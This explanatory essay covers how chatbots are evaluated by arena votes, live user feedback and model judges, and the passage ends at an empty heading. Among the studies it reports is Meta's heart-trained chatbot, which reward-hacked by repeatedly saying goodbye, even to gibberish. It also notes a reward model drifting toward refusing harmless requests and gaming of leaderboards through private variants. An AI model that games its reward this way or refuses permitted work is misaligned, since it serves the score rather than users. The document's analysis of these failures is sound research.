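Suppose three equally large groups of users compare chatbots A, B and C. People in a hurry rank them A, B, C; people who want company rank them B, C, A; and researchers rank them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the vote. If every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three chatbots the same score and wrongly predicts an even split in every match. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the chatbots were interchangeable.

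Li and colleagues looked for such cycles among seven chatbots and human speakers and found none. That is somewhat reassuring, but those chatbots clearly differed in quality, and cycles seem more likely among chatbots that are all competent and differ mainly in manner. Chiang and colleagues calculate error margins that remain valid when the formula is wrong. In that case, the margins apply to the best single summary of the votes, which may still predict a particular match poorly.

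### Length, formatting and tone

Voters also respond to presentation. Many users wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high. In response, LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added style to the Bradley-Terry calculation (*Does style matter?*, 2024). For each battle, the researchers divided the difference in length between the two replies by their combined length, so that 20 extra words matter more in a short reply than in a long one. They did the same for headers, lists and bold text. The calculation then estimated how much each feature helped a reply to win, and removed that effect from the models' scores.

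Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text had coefficients of 0.031 or less. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one wins about 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on the leaderboard.

| Model | Rank before adjustment | Rank after |
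|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The adjustment left the top model in first place but changed the order of many models below it. It may also have removed some of the credit for substance. A reply that works through a reasoning problem step by step is both longer and more likely to be right, and the calculation can't separate votes for length from votes for reasoning. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it wanted to run randomised trials. The site's default ranking now includes a style adjustment.

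Tone has a smaller effect than length. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis from the same site, very positive replies had a coefficient of 0.029 and negative ones −0.043, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emoji made almost no difference. These measures may miss sycophancy, since a chatbot can flatter someone in a neutral tone.

More worryingly, presentation may hide mistakes. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Its remedy, having judges score several qualities separately, made language models better at judging accuracy, but crowdworkers did not improve significantly. Loading time can also affect votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival voting leaderboard that adjusts for loading time, length and formatting.

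### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one version immediately ranked second on the leaderboard. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this was an "experimental" version of the Maverick model. It fell to fifth when the leaderboard adjusted for style. The standard version, which anyone could download, later ranked 32nd. The site, by then renamed LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, in which its replies were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

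In a statement quoted by AI News, Meta's spokesperson called the model a "chat optimized version we experimented with". LMArena replied, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to people. LMArena also changed its rules. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta hadn't said that the score came from a different model than the one it released to the public.

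The style adjustment moved the experimental model down three places, while the standard version ranked thirty places below it. Scores in the middle of the table were close together, so the gap in quality was smaller than the gap in rank suggests. Still, adjusting for length and formatting evidently didn't remove everything that Meta's tuning had added. What remained may have been partly better conversation and partly other ways of pleasing voters.

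Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. The study used data from about two million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Their main objection is that every score contains some luck, and a company that tests many variants and releases the highest scorer benefits from that luck. To demonstrate this, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

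LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers that the identical copies' error margins overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company could exploit this noise by submitting two identical copies and publishing only the higher score. With margins of about 20 points either way, doing so would gain about six points on average.

The two sides disagree much more about how many points a model would gain from many tests. Singh and colleagues give about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, which can't both be right for the same set-up. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimates the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. LMArena's estimate is more believable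 for the gain from luck alone, because new votes do correct a lucky score.

Collecting new votes doesn't remove the advantage a company gets from choosing among variants that really differ. A company with 27 variants can release the one voters like best, and voters will go on liking it. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That depends on whether voters' favourite is the best model, which is the question the length and Llama 4 results raised. Willison was disappointed by the site's first reply for a related reason. He argued that letting companies keep their other scores secret encourages them to game the site and hides useful information about how well they build models.

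Singh and colleagues also complained about unequal access to data, since a company whose models answer more prompts learns more about what visitors ask. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. LMArena answered that open models made up 40.9% in its own statistics. Adding Singh and colleagues' separate figure for fully open-source models brings their total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

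Singh and colleagues tested whether the site's data was useful by training a model on different mixtures. As the share of data from the site rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts and that a language model grades the answers. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as a gain in votes, but the result still suggests that knowing the site's typical prompts helps a developer do well on them.

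### Arena in late 2026

The site, now called Arena, has become a large business. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Visitors can also chat with a single model, build apps or have an agent do a task. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports annualised revenue of $100 million from evaluations that Arena sells to AI developers and other companies. The developers it ranks are therefore also its customers, which makes keeping private scores secret harder to defend.

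Under the rules that Arena (2026) updated in April, a developer can still test several variants, receive the results privately and release whichever it chooses. Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score and strictly limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time.

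Arena now gives each model a range of possible ranks as well as a single place because the top scores are so close. In the first week of September, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, give or take 5, from 27,189 votes, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 1504. All of the top ten had at least 1492, so the formula gives the leader only about a 52% chance of beating the model in tenth place. LMArena once described a gain of 11 points as minimal, but a gain of that size would cover most of the gap between tenth place and first.

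Perhaps the leading models are about equally good at what visitors ask for, or they may differ in ways visitors can't see. The votes don't show which. Arena has begun to add measures other than visitors' votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) announces rankings by reward models trained on past votes, and an Alignment Index that measures, among other things, whether agents take unauthorised actions. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a score based on how often an agent's commands fail. A person comparing two finished answers would be unlikely to notice unauthorised actions or failed commands.

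### What a preference vote can establish

If a chatbot wins 64% of a large blind vote, we can be fairly confident that the voters preferred its replies on the prompts they brought. For a retirement toast, that may be most of what a developer needs to know. The vote is weaker evidence about other people and other tasks. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and the average conversation in their data had only 1.3 turns. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive replies are to typical users, rather than performance in long tasks with real consequences. That criticism is too strong for a toast, where appealing to the reader is much of the task, but it is a reasonable worry about medical or financial advice.

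Votes can't show whether any of the chatbots is good enough. The scores calculated from them only compare chatbots with each other, so adding 100 points to every score wouldn't change the predictions of how often one chatbot would beat another. Voters can express some dissatisfaction with the "both are bad" button, but a ranking doesn't show it. A vote also doesn't record how much better the winner was, so a slightly nicer opening sentence can count as much as a warning that prevents a serious mistake.

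Suppose voters compare two replies to a person who has lost their job, and prefer the comforting one to the one that mentions unemployment benefit by 64% to 36%. They may have understood both replies and found the second one cold. If so, the developer should keep the advice and improve the tone. But if they didn't know that a claim takes weeks to process, the developer should probably ignore the vote. The developer can't tell which happened from the percentage alone, because it would be the same in both cases, and people vote long before anyone loses money by claiming late.

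## The case for feedback from people using the live system

Someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula finds out whether it works by pasting it in. A rater reading the transcript, or a visitor comparing two formulas on a voting site, may never try them. Supporters of live feedback argue that users often see what happens after the reply, and that they know what they wanted, including the details they left out of the message. In the necklace example, only the buyer knows whether the recipient wears silver.

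Users also find problems that nobody thought to test for. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about their use of chatbots, and 10 complained that chatbots gradually lose track of the original goal, a fault that single-prompt tests can't reveal. Live use also exposed the problem with the twelfth version of Meta's character chatbot, which the reward model had scored highly.

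*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) says more bluntly that a developer's real aim is to serve the people who use the model, not to satisfy raters.

### Star ratings in the Alexa Prize

Amazon tried live ratings on a large scale in 2017 with the Alexa Prize, a competition in which 16 university teams built chatbots for casual conversation. A user who asked the Alexa voice assistant for a chat got one of the chatbots at random, without being told which. Afterwards Alexa asked the user to rate, from one to five stars, how they felt about speaking with that chatbot again. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues report over a million conversations and hundreds of thousands of ratings in *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*. In most earlier studies of casual chatbots, people who had not taken part in the conversations rated them afterwards.

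Users disagreed a great deal. The standard deviation of their ratings was 1.5 stars, slightly more than the 1.4 expected if everyone picked a number at random. Some people wanted accurate answers, while others wanted a friendly listener. When a model predicted ratings from the words, length and speed of conversations, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the actual ratings.

A single rating is therefore nearly useless, but averaging many ratings gives a useful measure. With this much variation, a 0.1-star gap between two chatbots exceeds the usual margin of error once each has about 1,700 ratings. The averages also correlated with other signs of quality. Chatbots that gave more incoherent replies had lower average ratings (a correlation of −0.88), and those with longer typical conversations had higher ones (0.81). The teams could read users' comments and ratings as they worked,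 and the average rating rose from 2.76 to 3.16 before the finals.

The average also depended on who was rating. It was 3.0 among all users, 2.8 among people who had talked to the same chatbot at least twice, and 2.4 among evaluators Amazon had recruited to judge engagement. Ji and colleagues described these evaluators as Amazon employees, but Venkatesh and colleagues say they were more than 2,000 Alexa users. The correlation of 0.93 between their scores and everyone else's is therefore weaker evidence that experts and users want the same things than it seemed.

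### What users' actions may mean

Stars are explicit feedback, meaning that the user deliberately gives a verdict. Developers can also use implicit feedback, which they infer from what people do or say next. Each kind has an obvious reading and at least one other:

| Signal | What it may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs, stars and heart reactions | The user liked or disliked the reply | Few people react, and a heart may just be a way to say goodbye |
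| A correction in the next message | The reply had a mistake or ignored an instruction | The user may be wrong, or may have changed the request |
| Regenerating the reply | The first version was no good | The user may want a second idea |
| Leaving the conversation | The reply was dull or useless | The user may have what they needed |
| Returning another day | The service is useful or enjoyable | The user may come back out of habit |
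| Mouse and eye movements | The user read one reply more fully | The reply may be longer or harder to follow |

These signals can point in different directions. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, compared several of them on Chai, an app where people chat with invented characters. They trained reward models to predict different user actions. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score. After 30 days, the results compared with having no reward model were:

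| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still returning |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the lowest retention of the three. The retention figures have margins of about plus or minus 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two is probably real, but the gap between the last two could be chance. One possible explanation for longer conversations with lower retention is that people also send more messages when a chatbot misunderstands them. Regenerating a reply is at least a reaction to that reply, whereas someone may stop typing for reasons unrelated to the conversation.

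Conversation length also depends on how quickly the chatbot responds. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A team that compared a fast model with a slow one by conversation length alone could easily mistake speed for better conversation.

Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, within the margin of error. Models that predicted ratings of at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by about 9% and 10%. When most ratings are the top score, the lower ratings seem to be more useful to developers.

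Mouse and eye movements require no decision from the user. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded both about ten times a second while 59 paid crowdworkers asked chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. They used a webcam to estimate where each person was looking. In 695 comparisons, models given only the text picked the worker's preferred reply about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With mouse and gaze data, accuracy rose to 64%.

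That figure is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the test data. Without that step, accuracy was 61%. Mouse data helped more than webcam data, partly because people had to scroll through long replies. With short replies, the pointer's position often had little to do with where people were looking.

Crowdworkers who have to ask three questions and stay for at least 90 seconds may also read differently from someone in a hurry. Chang and colleagues raise the ethical concern that a company could record these movements without users' knowledge, a problem that a thumbs-up button doesn't have.

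### Who responds

Most users never rate a chatbot's responses. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 1–3% of users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a heart. Written feedback is more common but still unusual. Sharma and colleagues cite a set of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any.

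A large service can collect plenty of ratings even if few users respond, but the ratings will be misleading if those users aren't typical. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 users are happy and 1% of them press thumbs-up, while 10% of the 100 unhappy users press thumbs-down. The developer sees nine thumbs up and ten down, and concludes that fewer than half of users are satisfied. Having ten times as many users wouldn't correct the error, because the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down would stay the same.

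The direction of the bias depends on whether people are asked for feedback. On Chai, where the app asked for ratings, most people gave full marks. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages to ChatGPT, where nobody had asked for feedback, and found that 17% were negative and only 1% positive. Users of the two services may differ in how satisfied they are, but that hardly seems enough to explain the contrast. People tend to rate generously when an app asks, while unprompted feedback comes mostly from people who need something fixed.

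Some users give no feedback at all. Five of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed had little experience using chatbots for complex tasks. All five tended to give up when a conversation went wrong, and several hadn't known they could give feedback. A developer who relies only on corrections will therefore learn mainly from confident users.

Bias in who gives feedback matters less when a developer compares two versions of a chatbot. If the developer assigns users at random, and unhappy people are equally likely to complain about either version, then more complaints mean more unhappy people. The comparison is misleading if a new version makes people more or less likely to react without changing how satisfied they are.

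### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues tested the effects of training a chatbot to earn one of these signals, the heart that Meta AI users can choose after holding a finger on a reply. They first checked whether hearts were related to continued use. Among new users, a first-day heart rate 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. The researchers adjusted for how much people had used the chatbot on the first day, but people who like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

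They then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Hearted replies made up 10% of the examples, about a hundred times their natural share, so that the model had enough to learn from. The model scored a hearted reply higher than one without a heart 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals because people rarely give hearts to refusals.

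The score predicted hearts very well. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with its change in hearts in live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could estimate before release whether a new version would earn more hearts. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to raise the score, so the correlation didn't show whether the score would still predict hearts after such training.

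For that test, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 70 billion parameters. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score, which came from a reward model trained on expert raters' choices, and 0.3 on a safety score. Only the weight on hearts differed:

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
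| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its replies stayed about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The chatbot also learned to say goodbye, because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. People often use a heart to close a pleasant conversation. The chatbot answered one user's greeting by thanking them for the chat and wishing them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly.

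This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Han and colleagues saw it clearly only in the aggressive version and thought the moderate one struck a healthy balance, but the moderate version's goodbyes had already nearly tripled. Both versions also ended about half as many replies with a question. Some of the dropped questions were probably empty ones like "How can I help you further?", but a chatbot that asks fewer questions may also miss information it needs.

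Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model produces Bradley-Terry scores, where only the differences between scores are meaningful. If the table shows raw scores, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means that raters would prefer the baseline about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure would be about 52%. That is a real loss of helpfulness, but a smaller one than readers might infer from "16%". These preference rates are also only predictions, since the experiment doesn't report raters' judgements of the new replies.

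Hearts mostly measured warmth that users felt, and training on them produced more of it. But warmth is only part of a good conversation. OpenAI had a more serious form of this problem with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew.

### How much traffic a rare signal needs

The live test gave each version at least a million prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, the baseline would get 1,000 hearts from a million prompts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. When events are this rare, the margin of error on the difference between two counts is roughly:

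1.96 × √(first count + second count)

For the moderate version, the margin is 1.96 × √2,097, or about 90 hearts. The difference was 97, so the true gain could be anywhere from 7 to 187 hearts, or from under 1% to nearly 19%. For the aggressive version, the difference was 280 and the margin was about 94.

With 100,000 prompts per version, even the aggressive version's result would have been inconclusive, because the difference between about 128 hearts and 100 is within the margin of error of 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect, a rise of 9.7%, a developer would need about 1.7 million prompts per version. A service that sends 10,000 replies a day would take 200 days to collect just one million for each of two versions.

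The real margins of error are probably even wider, because Meta assigned users to versions but its calculation treats every prompt as independent, and one user can leave a dozen hearts. The 28% rise is large enough to remain significant with wider margins, but the 9.7% rise, which only just passed the usual test of significance, might not.

### Finding feedback in ordinary messages

Users who never press a button may still write "I asked for Python, not C++." Peng and colleagues set out to turn such messages into training data. They started with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and had a language model read each follow-up message and place the user's reaction on one of five levels:

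| Level | Example of a follow-up |
|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." |
| Error correction | "You calculated the last step wrong." |
| Neutral or unclear | "Okay, next question." |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." |

Positive reactions were scarce, so they looked for more among the neutral ones. If a neutral message was on the same topic as a positive message within two turns, they counted it as positive too. This added about 12,000 examples. They checked this rule on 20 cases and it held in 90% of them, which is weak evidence for so many new labels. They also used the language model to find complaints about correct refusals, and changed the labels of 572. Dropping the remaining neutral messages left about 186,000 examples.

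The reward model, WildReward, learns to rate a reply on the four remaining levels. It estimates the chance that the reply belongs above the first level, above the second and above the third, then adds the three chances to 1. If the chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6. Because WildReward scores every reply on the same scale, developers can compare answers to different questions, which they can't do reliably with scores from a model trained only on pairs of replies.

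WildReward did best where style could mislead. On the hard part of the RM-Bench test, where an attractive wrong answer competes with a plainer correct one, its larger version chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. Peng and colleagues think this is because people complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. That is plausible, and it would give feedback from live use an advantage over votes cast before anyone has used the answer. On another test, RewardBench, WildReward scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight conventional models.

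WildReward's scores also worked for training. Training a small Llama model with them raised its average across six tests from 58.1 to 62.6, while training it with a conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. With the amount of data held constant, reward models did better when the examples came from ten times as many users. This is some of the best evidence that live users, because they are more varied, offer more than a small team of raters can.

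The 572 corrected refusals made up only 0.3% of the data, but they had a large effect. With them, the smaller version of WildReward preferred a refusal to a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5% without them. However, when the request was harmless, the correction made the model prefer a helpful answer less often, down from 97.0% to 72.0%. Without the correction, users' complaints would have taught the model that refusing is nearly always bad, but the correction seems to have pushed it some way towards favouring refusals too much.

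WildReward's labels also reflect the judgment of the language model that assigned them. When a user's follow-up was unclear, the instructions let the model judge the reply for itself and mark it as positive or negative. Some of WildReward's success may therefore come from that model. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users' messages contain information that language models miss, a claim that belongs with the case for automated judges.

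### Learning from the reply to a reply

A different method needs no labels or reward models. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) noticed that a chatbot can usually improve its answer after seeing the user's complaint. They use that ability to work out which words of the original answer were at fault.

Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The chatbot answers yes, then adds that water is wet, and the user repeats the instruction. The method takes the original answer and calculates how likely the model was to write each word, first without the user's complaint and then with it:

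signal for a word = log(probability with the complaint / probability without it)

If the complaint lowers a word's probability from 0.50 to 0.05, the signal is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations. A positive signal makes a word more likely. In the example, the unnecessary words after "yes" get negative signals. If the user had moved on to an unrelated sum, the probabilities would hardly have changed, and the model would rightly have learned almost nothing.

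Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, chosen from WildChat because they contained feedback. The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B, for instance, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. Training on conversations picked at random helped less than training on those chosen for their feedback.

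Any gain is notable because the users had been complaining about answers from older OpenAI models. But the gains were in benchmark scores, and the experiments don't show that real users liked the new answers better. The method also adapted quickly to individual tastes. After 50 exchanges, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. But the "user" in that test was another language model with a fixed preference for short, casual, beginner-friendly answers, while real people change their minds and give less consistent hints.

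The method is also designed to favor what the user wants. A person who keeps pushing for a misleading or unsafe answer produces the same kind of signal as one who points out a bug. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish between the two without further safeguards.

Other attempts to learn from chat logs have been less successful. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether it helps to use the content of users' feedback as well as whether it is positive or negative. It helped on short questions written by researchers, but not on longer and more complex ones. This is a problem for supporters of live feedback, who value it most for the complicated tasks that people bring.

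### Why people write "try again"

Part of the problem is that users often say too little for anyone to learn from. The people Sharma and colleagues interviewed admitted to vague requests such as "Improve the flow", and many sent the same prompt again. One blamed "sheer laziness", but others could tell something was wrong and couldn't put it into words, or would have had to check every fact before they could say what to correct. Some had learned that detailed feedback didn't help, because the chatbot apologised and repeated the same answer.

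When a conversation went badly enough, people opened a new one, tried a different chatbot or finished the work themselves. This makes it especially hard to interpret why someone left a conversation. Someone who accepts a poor draft and fixes it by hand leaves much the same record as someone who got a perfect draft the first time. If someone instead starts again with a better prompt, the new conversation may look like a success, while the failure that led to it is in a separate log.

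Sharma and colleagues then built an interface that makes feedback easier to give. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, or compare two versions side by side. They could also open a panel where the chatbot asked short questions to find out what they meant. Twenty people did one writing task with this interface and another with ordinary ChatGPT.

| | ChatGPT | New interface |
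|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length, in characters | 242 | 585 |

The improvement in clarity could be due to chance, but the other three differences were statistically significant. The chatbot made about the same number of mistakes in both conditions, so the better feedback probably came from the interface. People could comment on a passage without describing where it was, and the questions prompted them to give details they would otherwise have left the chatbot to guess.

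The new interface also took more effort. Participants rated the finished writing and their own productivity about the same with either interface, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. The participants were also volunteers, recruited through technology companies and universities, who had agreed to spend at least 20 minutes on each task. People in a hurry to send an email would have the same extra work and no clear improvement in the email, so many would probably keep typing "try again".

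## The case for automated judges, and where they disagree with people

Most conversations end without a rating, and no company could pay people to read them all. Automated checks can grade every conversation. Some are code checks, which are programs that test a fixed property such as length. The rest are model judges, which are models that grade conversations against written instructions.

Supporters can argue that decent verdicts from a model judge on every conversation are more useful than a careful expert's better verdicts on very few, especially when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 5,000. Raters who read 400 conversations have a 92% chance of never seeing it. A model judge could read all 5,000, and even if it wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones, people would have only about 50 conversations to check.

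Automated judges are cheap. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, collected 129,770 verdicts from five model judges in about 24 hours for $237, or roughly 0.2 cents each. Each verdict scored one text on one quality. When Finch and colleagues had people rate whole conversations on eight qualities, each rating cost about 12 cents at $20 an hour. Those conversations were longer than most of Han and Kim's texts, which explains some of the difference, but the gap is still large. With model judges, a service that sends 10,000 replies a day could grade all of them on one criterion for about $18 a day.

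A model judge also works from the same text every time and doesn't get tired. A developer who changes a rubric can regrade last year's conversations overnight. The verdicts can still vary, though. When Han and Kim repeated some requests, Claude Haiku 4.5, set to choose the most likely word each time, changed its score in at most 2% of comparisons between runs. GPT-6 Luna changed its score in 9% to 25%, depending on the dataset. Developers can easily measure this variation by sending the same request again.

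### Which criteria suit code

Code is the better choice when a criterion depends only on what is on the page. If it depends on what the words mean or what the user wanted, a model has to read the conversation:

| Criterion | Suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The reply has fewer than 100 words | Code | A program can count them |
| The spreadsheet formula runs | Code | A program can try it |
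| The formula does what the user asked | Model judge, or code if someone has written test cases | The request has to be interpreted first |
| The reply needlessly repeats something | Model judge | Code can find the repetition, but the user may have asked for it |
| The reply asks a useful question | Model judge | Code can find a question mark, but "How can I help you further?" has one too |

Code checks are nearly free and give the same result every time, so it makes sense to run them first, but they probably cover only a small part of conversation quality. Han and Kim divided the rubrics of three published datasets into 75 smaller criteria and asked a language model to match them to four code checks, for repeated phrases, cut-off endings, stray formatting and words shared with a source text. The model matched none of the 75. A larger set of checks might have matched some, but judging most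 of the criteria requires reading the conversation.

### One judge call

One of Han and Kim's preliminary tests shows what a model judge receives and returns. In a conversation they invented, a user says that a clinic's directory gives Desk Azure as the place to collect a printed visit summary. The user then asks where to collect it, adding that the directory gives all the information needed. The reply is plainly bad because it asks which desk the directory names and which document the user is collecting, both of which the user has already said.

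The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, received this conversation with one of HealthBench's physician-written criteria. The reply fails the criterion's first step if it asks follow-up questions to get more context, and the second if it tells the user what further information would help. The judge must return "true" if the reply passes both steps and "false" otherwise, with an explanation.

The explanation was correct up to the last sentence. It said that the reply asked follow-up questions and should therefore fail the first step. It then concluded that the criterion was met, "meaning it fails the rubric requirement", and the verdict was "true", so the bad reply passed. GPT-6 Luna, on its lowest reasoning setting, also passed the reply, but it returned only a score, so the cause of that mistake is unknown.

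The trouble seems to come from a criterion that rewards the absence of something. "True" could mean that the reply asks questions or that it passes because it doesn't ask any. A developer could avoid this by asking the judge whether the reply requests more information, then reversing the answer in code.

Explanations make such mistakes easier to find but don't prevent them. HealthBench's official grading instructions ask for an explanation, yet in Han and Kim's main experiment they led to verdicts that matched the physicians' less closely than those from a plain version of the rubric. The official instructions scored 0.62 and the plain version 0.68, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights "met" and "not met" equally.

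### Order, length and self-preference

A model judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees two replies. Researchers test for this by showing the judge the same pair twice with the positions swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each position's share of wins was from 50% for 21 judges. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model that chose one position about 69% of the time. Larger models and those that reason before answering generally did better. But of three reasoning models the researchers expected to stay below 5 points, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

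The favoured position varies too. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) repeats the usual warning that judges prefer the answer they see first. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) compared judges on news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second. Its verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons. In 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in only 142 comparisons, and it preferred the second position much less strongly, so no single correction would work for both judges.

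According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the order in which two answers are presented affects a judge's choice most when they are close in quality. Answers are usually this close when a developer compares a new version of a chatbot with the last one.

The standard remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts match, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* does. This doubles the number of verdicts needed and leaves many close comparisons undecided. Some teams randomise the order instead, which stops the bias from favouring either chatbot on average but doesn't make individual verdicts better. With random ordering, a judge that always chose the second reply would give each chatbot a win rate of about 50%, and the developer might conclude that they were equally good.

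Grading one reply at a time avoids this problem, but the judge then picks a score from a list, and the order of that list may bias its choice in a similar way. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rearranging the list so that each score appears equally often in each position. It does the same with the criteria.

Length bias is harder to deal with. *Reliability without Validity* measures it as the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between the replies. Like the LMSYS adjustment for human votes, this measure can't separate padding from useful content. A cleaner test is to pad a reply with sentences that add nothing and see whether the judge's score rises.

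Judges also tend to favour their own writing. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier research that linked this to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Judges seem to give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, and their own writing is the most predictable. If that is right, using a judge from a different company helps only partly, since the same kinds of text will be predictable to models trained on similar data. The same paper cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data.

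*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* used two safeguards against self-preference. It compared only answers written by the same model, so neither answer had an advantage. It also had a judge from another provider regrade 50 questions, and the two judges agreed moderately well. The first safeguard suits a developer comparing two ways of using one model, but it doesn't help in choosing between a GPT model and a Claude model.

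A judge that does well on one kind of text may do badly on another. In *Reliability without Validity*, 11 of the 21 judges moved four or more places in the ranking from one benchmark to another. A developer therefore has to test a judge on conversations from the service it will grade.

### When the judge prefers the answer that is still wrong

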